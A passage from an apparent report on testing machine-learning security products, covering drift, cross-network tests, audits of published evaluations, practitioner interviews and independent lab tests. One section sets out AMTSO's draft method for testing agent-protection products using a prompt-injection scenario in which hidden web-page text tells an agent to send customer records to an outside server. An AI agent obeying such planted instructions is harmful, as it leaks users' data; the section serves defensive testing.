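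### Rejection and retraining

A module can abstain when it is unsure and leave the decision to an analyst, which researchers call *rejection*. The vendor can also retrain the model, usually after analysts have labelled the samples it was least sure about. Both responses use analyst time, which Pendlebury and colleagues counted over their 24-month test. The table converts their counts into working days, using an estimate they cite that an average company can label 80 samples a day:

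| Response | Apps to examine | Days of work | AUT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DREBIN, no response | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| DREBIN, rejection | 10,283 | 129 | 0.72 |
| DREBIN, retraining with 1% of apps labelled | 709 | 9 | 0.71 |
| DREBIN, retraining with 5% labelled | 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 |
| DREBIN, retraining with all labelled | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 |
| MaMaDroid, no response | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| MaMaDroid, rejection | 3,595 | 45 | 0.28 |
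| MaMaDroid, retraining with 1% labelled | 709 | 9 | 0.46 |

For DREBIN, nine days of labelling achieved nearly as much as 129 days of examining rejected apps. For MaMaDroid, rejection made the score worse.

Rejection works only if the module is less confident when it is wrong. Herzog and colleagues checked this by counting how many of each month's errors were among the 400 apps a detector was least sure about. Random selection would have caught 11.7% of the errors. The sixteen confidence scores they tested caught between 17% and 31%, so analysts would not have reviewed most of the errors.

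In one experiment, a threshold set at the start of each month was expected to reject about 400 apps. For nine of the sixteen scores, F1 on the remaining apps was lower than F1 on all apps. This can happen even if many of the rejected verdicts are wrong. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 malicious apps and flags 20 harmless ones. Its F1 is 2 × 60/(2 × 60 + 20 + 40), or 0.67. It then rejects 40 verdicts, of which 25 are correct detections, 10 are false positives and 5 are misses. The accepted verdicts contain 35 detections, 10 false positives and 35 misses, so F1 falls to 0.61. If analysts judge the rejected apps correctly, they and the detector together make fewer errors than the detector alone, but F1 on the accepted apps doesn't include the analysts' verdicts.

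Whether rejection improves results can depend on how a module calculates its confidence. One detector, HCC, lost 13.3 points of F1 with one confidence score and gained 4.1 with another, although its verdicts were the same in both cases. The most consistent gains, 6 to 7 points, came from Transcendent, which compares each new app with labelled examples of the class the model has chosen. The workload was also hard to control. The rejection quota averaged 11.7% of incoming apps, but the share that detectors rejected ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%. A test of rejection should therefore report the number of cases sent to analysts each month as well as the accuracy on the rest.

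Retraining tests often use reliable labels earlier than a vendor could get them. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, and Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before collecting their final verdicts. If a test retrains a model in March with labels that became reliable only in December, the model has information that no vendor would have had in March. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed immediate and correct labels in their experiment. *ADAPT* (2025) reduces the need for analysts by using the model's own predictions as labels (pseudo-labelling), but confident mistakes can then enter the training data. Each update also needs an item-by-item comparison with the old version, like the one Krisiloff made.

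### Another network, another customer

To test whether an intrusion detector works on other networks, researchers train it on traffic from one network and run it unchanged on traffic from another. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) did this with two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and TON IoT. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was 95.1% accurate when trained and tested on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% accurate when trained and tested on TON IoT. Its accuracy was below 40% when it was trained on either dataset and tested on the other.

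When a model is trained on one dataset and tested on another, the two datasets may contain different types of attack. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) compares only "attack" and "harmless" verdicts across two institutions' data, because a model cannot classify an attack as a type that was absent from its training data.

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, looked for the cause of such failures by training four small models on traffic from one industrial network and testing them on two others. Earlier research had shown that a model can score well by memorising which port numbers the attacks in a collection use. To prevent this, Hakim and colleagues replaced each port number with one of four broad categories. The two best models still relied mainly on those categories. The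 most influential category was 96 times more common in attacks on the training network than in attacks on one test network, and 435 times more common than in attacks on the other. A tester can make the same comparison before running any model, by counting how often each important feature value occurs in attacks on the training network and on the new one.

They also found that the share of attacks in the test can change which network looks harder. An invented example shows how:

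| Network | Attacks detected | Harmless connections flagged | F1 with 50% attacks | F1 with 10% attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| B | 70% | 1% | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The detector appears to do better on A when half the connections are attacks. When 10% are attacks, it does better on B because false positives outweigh the extra detections. Labelled traffic from the new network can help a model adapt, but the benefit varied considerably between models in the experiment.

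One of the networks had no data on TCP flags, which mark the stages of a connection, so Hakim and colleagues filled those features with zeros. They report this as a limitation. As with the missing login count in the fault-injection example, a zero can also be a real value, so the substitution may have caused some of the errors on that network.

When a malware scanner is deployed at a new customer, the harmless software it scans changes most. Test collections often represent such software poorly. *LFreeDA* (2025) took its harmless files from clean installations of Windows and common applications, which would not include an engineering firm's in-house tools. The files also had no dates, so the experiment had to assume that harmless software changes little over time. A threshold set on such a collection may flag more harmless files than intended, as in Ponte and colleagues' experiment. Before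 letting the product block anything, a customer can measure its own false-positive rate by scanning the installers and scripts it already uses.

### Load, lost packets and encryption

In a load test, the tester replays the same traffic at increasing speeds, with known attacks mixed in. Suppose a detector can score 5,000 connections a second and holds each one for at most 200 milliseconds. At 4,000 a second, it scores all of them. At 6,000 a second, the queue reaches the 200-millisecond limit after about a second, and from then on about 1,000 connections a second time out. If the product fails open, one connection in six passes without a score, although every component is working. A test that measures accuracy only on scored connections would show no drop.

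Packet loss changes a model's inputs. *Practical and Configurable Network Traffic Classification Using Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021) describes traffic by the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of packet sizes and of the gaps between packets. If packets arrive every 10 milliseconds and the sensor misses one in ten at random, the mean gap rises to about 11 milliseconds and the standard deviation from zero to about 3.5, although the traffic has not changed. Some detectors also use loss itself as evidence. The inputs in *Effect of Imbalanced Datasets on Security of Industrial IoT Using Machine Learning* (2019) include traffic load and the percentage of packets that were dropped or sent again, so a poor connection could look like an attack.

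The tester should vary where and why packets are lost. *Congestion or No Congestion* (2024) separates losses due to congestion from those due to a bad wireless signal. Congestion losses grow with traffic, whereas wireless losses can occur on a quiet network. An overloaded sensor can also miss packets that reach their destination. This doesn't trigger a retransmission, so the detector never receives them.

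Encryption hides the content of packets but leaves their size and timing visible. A tester can find out how much a detector depends on content by running each attack with and without encryption and comparing the verdicts. Products that decrypt traffic before inspecting it need more computing time per connection, so the load test should include encrypted traffic. Public results on load, packet loss and encryption seem to be scarcer than results on changes over time or between networks, so buyers may have to run these tests themselves.

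### A test matrix for one product

The intrusion detector from the fault-injection example blocked 190 of 200 attacks and 20 of 20,000 harmless connections under normal conditions. This matrix lists tests of the same product under changed operating conditions, without injecting faults. The limits are again invented.

| Condition | Procedure | Measures | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later months | Keep the model fixed; each month, run 200 recent attacks and 20,000 harmless connections from that month | Monthly results and their slope | At least 180 attacks blocked every month; detection rate falls by at most 1 point a month |
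| Another network | Install the product at a second site without retraining | Attacks blocked; false positives; precision at the site's expected share of attacks | At least 180 attacks blocked; at most 40 harmless connections blocked |
| New business software | Record traffic from 50 applications the company uses | False positives for each application | No application blocked repeatedly |
| Heavy load | Replay traffic at 50%, 100% and 150% of the rated speed | Unscored connections; delay; attacks blocked | Every connection scored within 200 ms up to 100%; at 150%, a warning within a minute and a log of unscored connections |
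| Packet loss | Drop 1%, 5% and 10% of packets, first on the network and then only at the sensor | Attacks blocked; false positives; warnings | At least 180 attacks blocked at 5% loss; a warning whenever the sensor misses packets |
| Encrypted traffic | Run each attack with and without encryption | Attacks blocked only when unencrypted | None, except attack types the vendor has listed as needing readable content |

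If the detector can abstain, each run should also record how many connections the detector refers to analysts. A product that meets every other limit by referring 2,000 connections a day would overwhelm a team that can examine only 80.

The limit of 180 blocked attacks out of 200 allows for chance variation. If the true detection rate is 95% and the attacks are independent, the number blocked has a standard deviation of about 3, so results between 184 and 196 are to be expected. For load, packet loss and encryption, the tester can detect smaller changes by reusing the same attacks and comparing the verdicts one by one. The later-months test needs new attacks each time, so small differences between two months may be due to chance.

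## Audits of published evaluations and interviews with practitioners

Putting samples in time order, or using a realistic share of attacks, improves a test only if testers actually do it. To find out, some researchers audit published evaluations, which means checking the papers and the code behind them for mistakes. Others interview the people who buy, run and build the products. (Organisational audits, which examine a company's procedures, are a separate matter.)

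### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous ten years.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the detector will encounter |
| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time |
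| Data snooping | Training uses information that nobody would have in practice, such as later samples |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns a pattern that goes with attacks only in this collection |
| Biased parameter selection | The tester chooses settings or thresholds with the help of the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | The paper does not compare the method with simpler ones |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The score hides errors that matter, such as false positives |
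| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | The tests take place only in a laboratory, and the paper does not discuss practical limits |
| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attacks on the model itself |

Two researchers reviewed each paper independently, and a third helped settle disputes. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Unsuitable threat models, lab-only evaluations and unsuitable performance measures each affected more than half. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. The true numbers may be higher, because the reviewers did not count a pitfall when a paper gave too little information. This often happened with parameter selection, since many papers did not describe how the researchers had tuned their models.

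Arp and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who wrote the 30 papers. Of the 135 they contacted, 49 replied, and all 49 accepted that at least one pitfall might affect their own work.

The researchers corrected some of the pitfalls in four experiments to measure how much they can affect results. One experiment used DREBIN, the Android detector from the time-ordered tests. The researchers first combined harmless apps from Google Play with malware from Chinese app stores, a mixture that easily arises when sampling from a large public collection. They then replaced the malware with samples from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the detector missed about four times as much malware. In the first dataset, the address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the model had partly learned to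 recognise the store.

In another experiment, Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of several neural networks, with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune detected 88.2% of the attack packets and the rule detected 99.6%. The rule did well because traffic volume changed sharply and all harmless activity seemed to stop when the attack began. Arp and colleagues argue that a test this easy cannot justify a complicated detector, though they do not claim that the rule would work on a real network.

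Differences in test design may also explain why studies disagree about which algorithm is best. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) describes three comparisons of intrusion detectors. In the first, random forests came first with 99.9% accuracy, ahead of two types of neural network at 98%. Deep feed-forward networks came first in the second comparison, and recurrent networks came first in the third. The studies differ in every aspect of test design known to change such scores by more than the gaps between the algorithms, so Le concludes that test design is the most likely explanation.

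### How a threshold chosen on the test set inflates a score

Suppose a tester has five attacks and five harmless files, and later receives ten more files from the same source. The detector gives them these scores:

| Files | Attacks | Harmless files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test set | 0.92, 0.85, 0.77, 0.71, 0.66 | 0.63, 0.48, 0.35, 0.22, 0.10 |
| New files | 0.94, 0.81, 0.74, 0.68, 0.59 | 0.69, 0.52, 0.37, 0.25, 0.14 |

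If the tester looks at the test scores and sets the threshold at 0.65, the detector gets all ten test files right. With the same threshold, it gets eight out of ten new files right, missing one attack and flagging one harmless file. The gap between 0.63 and 0.66 appeared in the first ten files by chance. If the tester had instead used separate *validation* data to set a threshold of 0.55, the detector would have got nine out of ten right on both sets, and the test result would have matched its later performance.

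Choosing among saved versions of a model has the same effect. Training programs often save a version, called a *checkpoint*, after each pass through the data. Suppose seven checkpoints each have a true detection rate of 50% and their results are independent. On a test with ten attacks, there is a 73% chance that at least one checkpoint detects seven or more. A researcher who reports only the best checkpoint will usually overstate the detection rate, even though each result is genuine.

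### Test labels in the code of intrusion detectors

The most detailed recent audit, *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, September 2026), examined nine publicly released provenance-based intrusion detectors. These detectors represent activity on a computer as a graph whose nodes are processes, files and network connections and whose links are events, such as a process opening a file. For each detector, Moon, Kim and Pyeon worked from one exact version of the code and looked for the lines that choose the checkpoint and the threshold. They also ran four of the detectors using the original code.

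| Detector | How the released code makes the choice | Uses attack labels from the test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | Takes the threshold that gives a preset detection rate on the test set | Yes |
| ThreaTrace | Retrains until the detection rate on the test set exceeds 80% and precision exceeds 70% | Yes |
| Orthrus | Keeps the checkpoint with the best test score | Yes |
| Velox | Keeps the checkpoint with the best test score | Yes |
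| Flash | Uses all training stages instead of picking the best | No |
| NodLink | Sets the threshold from scores on harmless training data | No |
| CAPTAIN | Uses a fixed checkpoint and thresholds learned from harmless data | No |
| ProvCTDG | Chooses the checkpoint on validation data and uses a fixed threshold | No |
| Kairos | Uses fixed daily cut-offs of unknown origin | Unclear |

Someone who read MAGIC's paper but not its code would have missed the problem, because the paper describes a threshold based on the false-positive rate on harmless data. PIDSMaker, a shared framework for comparing such detectors, also picks checkpoints by their test scores for every detector it includes, so researchers who use its default setting can repeat the mistake without knowing it.

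Moon and colleagues then measured the effect on Orthrus and Velox. They used recordings released by DARPA, the US defence research agency, of attacks on two systems, CADETS and THEIA. They trained 40 copies of each detector for each recording and evaluated seven checkpoints per copy. The table gives the average *attack detection precision* (ADP), which is close to 1 if the detector ranks some part of every attack above all harmless activity.

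| Recording and detector | Checkpoint with the best test score | Checkpoint that was best for the other 39 copies | Last checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CADETS, Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| CADETS, Velox | 0.334 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| THEIA, Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.311 | 0.274 |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Using the last checkpoint, which requires no test labels, lowered the score by 0.16 to 0.33, or roughly half. Most of the gain had come from picking, for each copy, whichever checkpoint happened to suit the test set. If the last checkpoint were simply worse because training went on too long, the checkpoint that worked best for the other 39 copies should have kept most of the advantage, but it kept very little.

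Under every rule, Orthrus did better on CADETS and Velox did better on THEIA, so someone choosing between them would have made the same choice but expected about twice the performance. The effect was smaller in a wider comparison of 30 configurations. The score fell in 26 of them, but the median fall was only 0.032, partly because many detectors scored close to zero under either rule.

### What counts as a detection

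The way a test counts detections can affect results even more than the choice of checkpoint. On CADETS, ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms, but only seven were on nodes that its own list labels as attacks, a precision of 0.7%. The reported precision was 93.8%. The scoring program counts a missed attack node as detected if it lies within two links of a detected one, and ignores false alarms within two links of an attack node. It therefore counted 12,847 attack nodes as detected, although ThreaTrace had raised no alarm on 12,840 of them.

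An alarm near an attack can help an analyst, but proximity is weak evidence that the alarm is useful. Moon and colleagues found that 79% of Velox's false alarms on CADETS were within two links of an attack node, but so were 82% of comparable harmless nodes that had raised no alarm.

The labels were also in dispute. One public list of attack nodes in the CADETS data has 12,852 entries and another has 46. The same set of MAGIC alarms had a precision of 94.4% when scored against the first list and below 0.1% against the second. Moon and colleagues do not claim to know which list is right.

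They also found a programming error that raised one of Velox's scores. Velox is supposed to use only fixed attributes of each node, such as its type or name. Because the code reuses a block of memory, a node with attributes x that is the target of d events in a batch enters the model as (1 + 1/d)x. The input therefore also depends on how busy the node is. Correcting the error lowered the average ADP on CADETS from 0.55 to 0.18 but made no clear difference on THEIA. Researchers who only reproduced the original score would have attributed all of it to the fixed attributes.

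A threshold chosen without test labels can still be poor. One common rule raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds the highest score in a set of harmless validation data. If later harmless data are similar, each later harmless node has a 1/(N + 1) chance of exceeding the threshold, where N is the number of validation nodes. With 300,000 harmless nodes to check, a validation set of 100,000 nodes gives about three false alarms, and a set of 1,000 gives about 300. In one of Moon and colleagues' experiments, reducing the validation data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, with the same model and test scores.

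An audit covers only what researchers have released, so it cannot recover discarded experiments or explain a constant like the ones in Kairos if nobody recorded where it came from. The nine detectors are also research software, so the findings do not show how commercial vendors choose their thresholds.

### What practitioners say about false alarms and explanations

Interviews can reach users of products whose code is secret. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022. Seven were managers, and the others included analysts, engineers, developers and researchers. The interviewers asked what tools the practitioners used, how machine learning compared with hand-written rules, and whether various explanations of a model's output would help them.

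False positives were the main complaint about machine learning. Participants said they or their customers would drop a tool that produced too many. They were more tolerant of missed attacks, because every tool misses some and another tool may catch them. Interviews may understate how often products miss attacks, because analysts have to deal with every false alarm but learn of a missed attack only if something else reveals it.

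Participants had mixed opinions of explanations that show which features led to a verdict. These explanations helped them check the model, but participants also wanted to know what had happened on the network and what to do next, which the explanations do not show. One manager compared machine-learning alerts to a car's "check engine light". Hand-written rules were not always clearer, and the same manager described having to find whoever wrote a rule to learn what an alert meant.

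Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The practitioners all worked in security operations centres and had used language models. They listed possible uses for these models, drew an ideal workflow, argued against it, and rated five risks, including invented output and over-reliance.

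False alarms were still a problem. One manager's language model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft, because they were large encrypted transfers and the model had no information about the backup schedule. But as participants handed more work to language models, they worried more about missed attacks, because analysts might stop checking the output. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks, but valued them for writing reports and summarising news of threats. Thurner and colleagues recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation. About half the participants raised the idea of using a language model to find anomalies in logs, but this was only an expectation, so the interviews provide no evidence of how well it works.

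Studies differ on whether false positives are the main problem. Thurner and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which practitioners were more concerned about conflicts between managers, who focused on metrics, and analysts, who cared about usability, than about false positives.

### Testing before purchase

Neither interview study had a research question about testing before purchase, so there is little evidence on it. One researcher told Mink and colleagues that he checks new rules and new models the same way, by running them on historical data and looking for false positives. Thurner and colleagues mention earlier studies that attributed the low use of machine learning in operations centres partly to customers' inability to test models well enough for high-security environments.

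Some of Thurner and colleagues' participants described their own trials. One centre built a tool based on a language model and ran it on more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filters. The analyst was "pleasantly surprised" by how well it recognised phishing. This is a reasonable way to look for attacks that the existing filter misses, but to estimate false positives the centre would also have to run the tool on a large sample of ordinary mail.

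Practitioners' accounts may also make testing sound more careful than it is. Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have exaggerated how thoroughly they check a model's output, or concealed uses their employers had not approved. People who volunteer for a study of language models may be unusually interested in them. Both samples are too small to estimate how common a practice is across the industry.

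### Where audits and interviews agree

Both kinds of evidence suggest that published scores often leave out what matters to customers. Arp and colleagues found unsuitable performance measures in more than half of the papers, and Mink and colleagues' participants would reject a product because of its false positives, which an accuracy figure can hide. In the authors' survey, 92% agreed that a related problem, lab-only evaluation, is frequent in security papers. Such evaluation can miss problems like the one in the backup example, because a public test collection does not contain a particular company's backup schedule.

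The audits and interviews both support comparing machine learning with simpler methods. A packet-counting rule outperformed Kitsune on an easy test, and several practitioners preferred rules for attacks with well-defined behaviour. One practitioner interviewed by Mink and colleagues estimated that rules can handle over 90% of detection, leaving the rest to machine learning. A buyer can test this estimate by running a product with and without its machine-learning module.

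Arp and colleagues consider it mandatory to test a detector against an attacker who adapts to it, but only 4 of the 18 practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study named robustness to attacks on the model itself as an important factor in choosing a tool. The practitioners may be right that other problems take up more of their time. But if customers do not ask for these tests, vendors have less reason to run them or publish the results.

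## Independent tests of shipped products

Customers who cannot build their own test bench can turn to laboratories that test finished products and publish the results. A laboratory installs the product, attacks the machines or software it protects, and records what happens. The result reflects the whole product, including its signatures, its settings and whether it fails open or closed, so it seldom shows what the ML module contributed. If a signature stops an attack at the first step, the laboratory records a success even though the model may never have scored anything.

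### From the test plan to the report

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit body whose members include vendors and laboratories, sets rules for how vendors and laboratories deal with each other. Under AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), a laboratory writes a test plan and notifies the vendors whose products it may include. It must send at least one notice between two months and five business days (counting only Monday to Thursday) before the test starts. A vendor can then register as a participant and work with the laboratory, but the laboratory can test the product even if the vendor does not.

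The laboratory also collects its samples and checks that each is a real threat. AMTSO wants laboratories to disclose where the samples came from and who had access to them beforehand. A vendor that received them early could write signatures for them, and its product would do better in the test than against unfamiliar attacks.

A product's configuration can decide its test result. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, tests products that watch computers for signs of an intruder. One of its tests follows an attack through 14 stages. A product that blocked the attack at the second stage could not report the other 12, so AV-Comparatives (2026) ran the products in detection-only mode. This is a fair way to compare what analysts would see, but it does not measure how often a product stops an attack, which AV-Comparatives tests separately.

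After the run, the laboratory may show each vendor the evidence about its product and let the vendor dispute the findings, a step that AMTSO's standard treats as optional. *Ryan Liles master of technical diplomacy* is Ciminnisi's interview with the man who arranges outside tests of Cisco's products. When laboratories obtain a product without involving Cisco and get poor results, Liles discusses their method with them, including whether they deployed the product correctly. If they did not, the test measured their mistake. But customers make such mistakes too, so results with the default settings are worth publishing next to results with the vendor's preferred settings.

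Disputes can also bias a score, because a vendor has no reason to contest a success recorded by mistake. Suppose a product really stops 90 of 100 attacks, but the laboratory wrongly records four successes as misses and four misses as successes. The recorded score is still 90. If the vendor contests only the four false misses, the score rises to 94. A laboratory can reduce this bias by rechecking some of the successes too.

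A test report may contain a number for each attack or only a certificate. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) announced that 11 of 14 products reached the 92% pass mark in a test of 50 attack scenarios. A pass mark makes small differences look large. If 92% simply meant stopping at least 46 of 50 independent attacks, a product that stops 90% of such attacks in the long run would pass 43% of the time, and one that stops 95% would fail about 10% of the time.

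AMTSO can confirm that a public test complied with its standard. The confirmation covers notice, equal access for vendors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and the right to comment on the test without retribution. AMTSO states at the start of the standard that the confirmation does not cover accuracy. The laboratory chooses the attacks, the harmless activity and the pass mark, so it could treat every vendor alike and still use attacks that few customers will ever encounter.

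### Testing products that protect AI agents

An *AI agent* is a system in which a model can plan, use tools, read data and act for a user. Some security products now inspect an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. These products are hard to test because the model itself may refuse to carry out an attack, which makes the product seem to have worked when it did nothing.

AMTSO adopted guidelines for testing agentic security products on 2 September 2026, according to its *Documents* page. The details here come from the 18 June draft, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (AMTSO, 2026), so the adopted version may differ. In its June announcement, AMTSO (2026) described the guidelines as "developed at speed" by its newest working group. The contributors came from vendors such as Gen Digital and F-Secure and from laboratories such as AV-TEST and SecureIQLab.

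Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page. Hidden text on the page instructs the agent to send customer records to an outside address. The records are invented, and the tester controls the server at that address. The tester first runs the scenario with the security product absent or disabled, a step called *baseline validation*. If the records reach the server, the scenario is valid.

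If an attack fails even without the product, the tester should not count the scenario as a missed attack, because there was nothing for the product to stop. The server may be unreachable, or a new version of the model may ignore the hidden text. The tester also runs the harmless tasks without the product, so that a task that never worked is not mistaken for a false positive.

AMTSO considers it better still to repeat the baseline after the test. If the provider updates the model on Wednesday and the attack stops working, a product tested on Thursday will appear to do better than one tested on Tuesday. The second baseline would reveal the change.

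With the product switched on, each run of a valid scenario then has one of six outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Prevented | The product removes the hidden text, blocks the transfer, or asks the employee, who declines |
| Detected but not prevented | The product raises an alert, but the records reach the server |
| Model refusal | The model declines to send the records, and the product does nothing |
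| Model recognition | The model remarks that the page looks suspicious, but the records reach the server and the product does nothing |
| Missed | The records reach the server, and the product does nothing |
| Inconclusive | The tester cannot tell what happened, for example because the logs contradict each other |

A product gets the same credit whether it removes the hidden text or blocks the transfer at the last moment. An alert after the records have left counts only as detection. To determine which outcome occurred, testers should prefer evidence they can observe, such as network recordings or the contents of their own server, over the vendor's account.

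Model refusals need their own category because the customer may use a different model, or the provider may change the one tested. The agent could then carry out attacks that it refused during the test. AMTSO makes an exception if the product demonstrably caused the refusal, for example by adding a warning to the text before the model read it.

Counting a request for approval as prevention creates a loophole. A product that asked the employee about every transfer would prevent every attack of this kind as long as the employee always chose correctly. But someone who sees 50 such requests a day will soon approve them without reading. AMTSO therefore wants reports to distinguish automatic blocking from protection that depends on the user, and to describe whether the request gives the user enough information to decide sensibly.

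The tests for false positives use legitimate work that resembles an attack. AMTSO's examples include an authorised bulk export to an approved internal destination, a password scan requested by a developer, and a summary of a web page that contains security terms. The bulk export looks much like the theft in the example, except for the destination and the permission. A product that recognised attacks only by the amount of data would misclassify one of the two. Testers should report false positives separately from the attack results, because an average of the two could hide that a product blocks ordinary work.

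The draft lets the tester weight every scenario equally in the first tests, so an agent that leaks a password may lower a product's score no more than one that edits the wrong calendar entry. It also lets the tester decide how many repeated runs to do. Repeated runs matter because a model may refuse an attack once and carry it out the next time.

### One set of results, several scores

In an invented test, a laboratory prepares 100 attack scenarios, and 88 pass baseline validation. With the product switched on, it prevents 50 attacks, detects 10 without preventing them and misses 11. The model refuses 15, and two runs are inconclusive. No run ends in model recognition. A vendor or laboratory could calculate any of these percentages from the same results:

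| Calculation | Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | Counts 12 attacks that never worked against the product |
| 50 of 88 | 57% | Share of valid attacks that the product prevented |
| 50 of 71 | 70% | The same share without refusals and inconclusive runs |
| 65 of 88 | 74% | Share of valid attacks that the product prevented or the model refused |
| 60 of 71 | 85% | Share that the product prevented or detected, without refusals and inconclusive runs |

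An advertisement that claimed "85% detection" would be correct, although 21 of the 88 attacks succeeded.

The 57% score depends partly on the model the product protects. If the laboratory repeated the test with a more cautious model that refused 35 attacks instead of 15, and two runs were again inconclusive, 51 attacks would remain. The product would still prevent 70% of those, or 36, but its share of all valid attacks would fall from 57% to 41%, even though it worked as well as before. These scores are comparable only if every product protects the same version of the same model.

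The 70% depends less on the model, but it may overstate the product's protection, because it is based on the assumption that the product would have stopped the 15 refused attacks as often as the rest. If a product screens text before the model reads it, any attack the model refused had already got past the screen. The product might still have blocked a later tool call, but nobody can know, because the model never made one. Without the two inconclusive runs, the product would have prevented 58% of the attacks if it had stopped none of the refused ones, and 76% if it had stopped them all.

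Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if the 71 scenarios are independent and represent real attacks well, a score of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 81%, so a rival product that scores 75% may be no better. For these reasons, a report should give the count for every outcome so that readers can calculate the rates themselves.

### SecureIQLab's test of AI firewalls

SecureIQLab, a laboratory in Texas, began testing AI firewalls before AMTSO had finished its draft. SecureIQLab (2026) announced 32 scenarios covering a model's input, its output and the documents it retrieves. It considered up to 20 vendors and called the test "non-commissioned". According to AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the laboratory issued its notice on 23 March for a start on 4 April, only seven business days by AMTSO's count. The planned publication date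 was 20 July.

If the 32 scenarios were independent attacks chosen at random, a product that stopped them all could still miss up to 9% of similar attacks, at 95% confidence. That is enough scenarios to find large gaps, such as a product that does not check retrieved documents at all, but too few to rank good products.

SecureIQLab uses AI agents to generate the attacks and adapt them during the test, so vendors have no fixed list of attacks to prepare for. But two products may face different attacks. SecureIQLab says its agents learn from each engagement, so a product tested in the last week could also face a more experienced attacker than one tested in the first. To make the comparison fair, the laboratory could save the attacks that worked against any product and run them all against every product at the end. The audit trail it keeps of each test should make this possible.

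AMTSO's listing shows when SecureIQLab gave notice, but not how it scored the products. Before using the scores, a buyer should find out how the lab treated model refusals, because the invented example shows that this choice alone can change a result by more than ten points.

### MITRE's evaluations and the vendors that left

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs government-funded research centres, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, it imitates a known group of attackers step by step and records how each product reports each step. It does not rank the participants. MITRE published the most recent results, from the Enterprise 2025 round, in December 2025. Participants in that round included CrowdStrike, ESET, Sophos and Trend Micro.

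A vendor can therefore calculate its own score, and any claim of "100% detection" depends on what the vendor chose to count. *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, applied a stricter count to the 2025 results. It included only alerts that showed an analyst which technique the attacker was using and why, and it excluded any that appeared only after the vendor changed the configuration during the test.

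| Attackers imitated | Steps | Reported by the median product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered Spider, mainly misuse of accounts and cloud services | 62 | 21 (34%) |
| Mustang Panda, mainly phishing and malware | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| Both | 90 | 33 (37%) |

(The medians do not add up because a different product can be in the middle each time.) Three of the 11 products reported 89 or 90 steps and raised no false alarms. The weakest product reported ten. One product reported 23 of the 28 malware steps and none of the 62 in the cloud scenario, so its total describes neither case well. For a company that keeps most of its data in cloud services, the results on the 62 cloud steps are the most relevant.

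MITRE has also counted false alarms since 2024, by including harmless activity in its scenarios. In the strict recount, the products raised 40 in total. One with strong detection raised 12, and two with below-average detection raised nine each, so detecting more attacks does not have to mean raising more false alarms. These counts are not false-positive rates, because MITRE plants only a small selection of the harmless activity that could cause an alarm. The number of alerts also matters. IT-Administrator cites a calculation by the research company Forrester that one participant in 2024 produced more than a million alerts in three scenarios.

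Participation in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Poireault (2026) in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*. (IT-Administrator gives 31 for 2023.) Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks announced that they would not take part in the 2025 round, and IT-Administrator reports that all three said they wanted to use their resources elsewhere. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* also attributes the absences to vendors putting their own product work first, and adds economic conditions as a likely reason. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, conceded that the test may have become too hard. He told Poireault's magazine that MITRE makes it harder each year to push the industry forward, and "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right".

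None of these accounts shows whether a vendor also feared a poor result. Palo Alto Networks, at least, still takes part in outside tests. It joined a new programme by the British laboratory SE Labs, and AV-Comparatives certified its products in both of the 2026 tests mentioned above. But a vendor risks less with AV-Comparatives than with MITRE, because AV-Comparatives does not name the products that fail, while MITRE publishes every participant's results.

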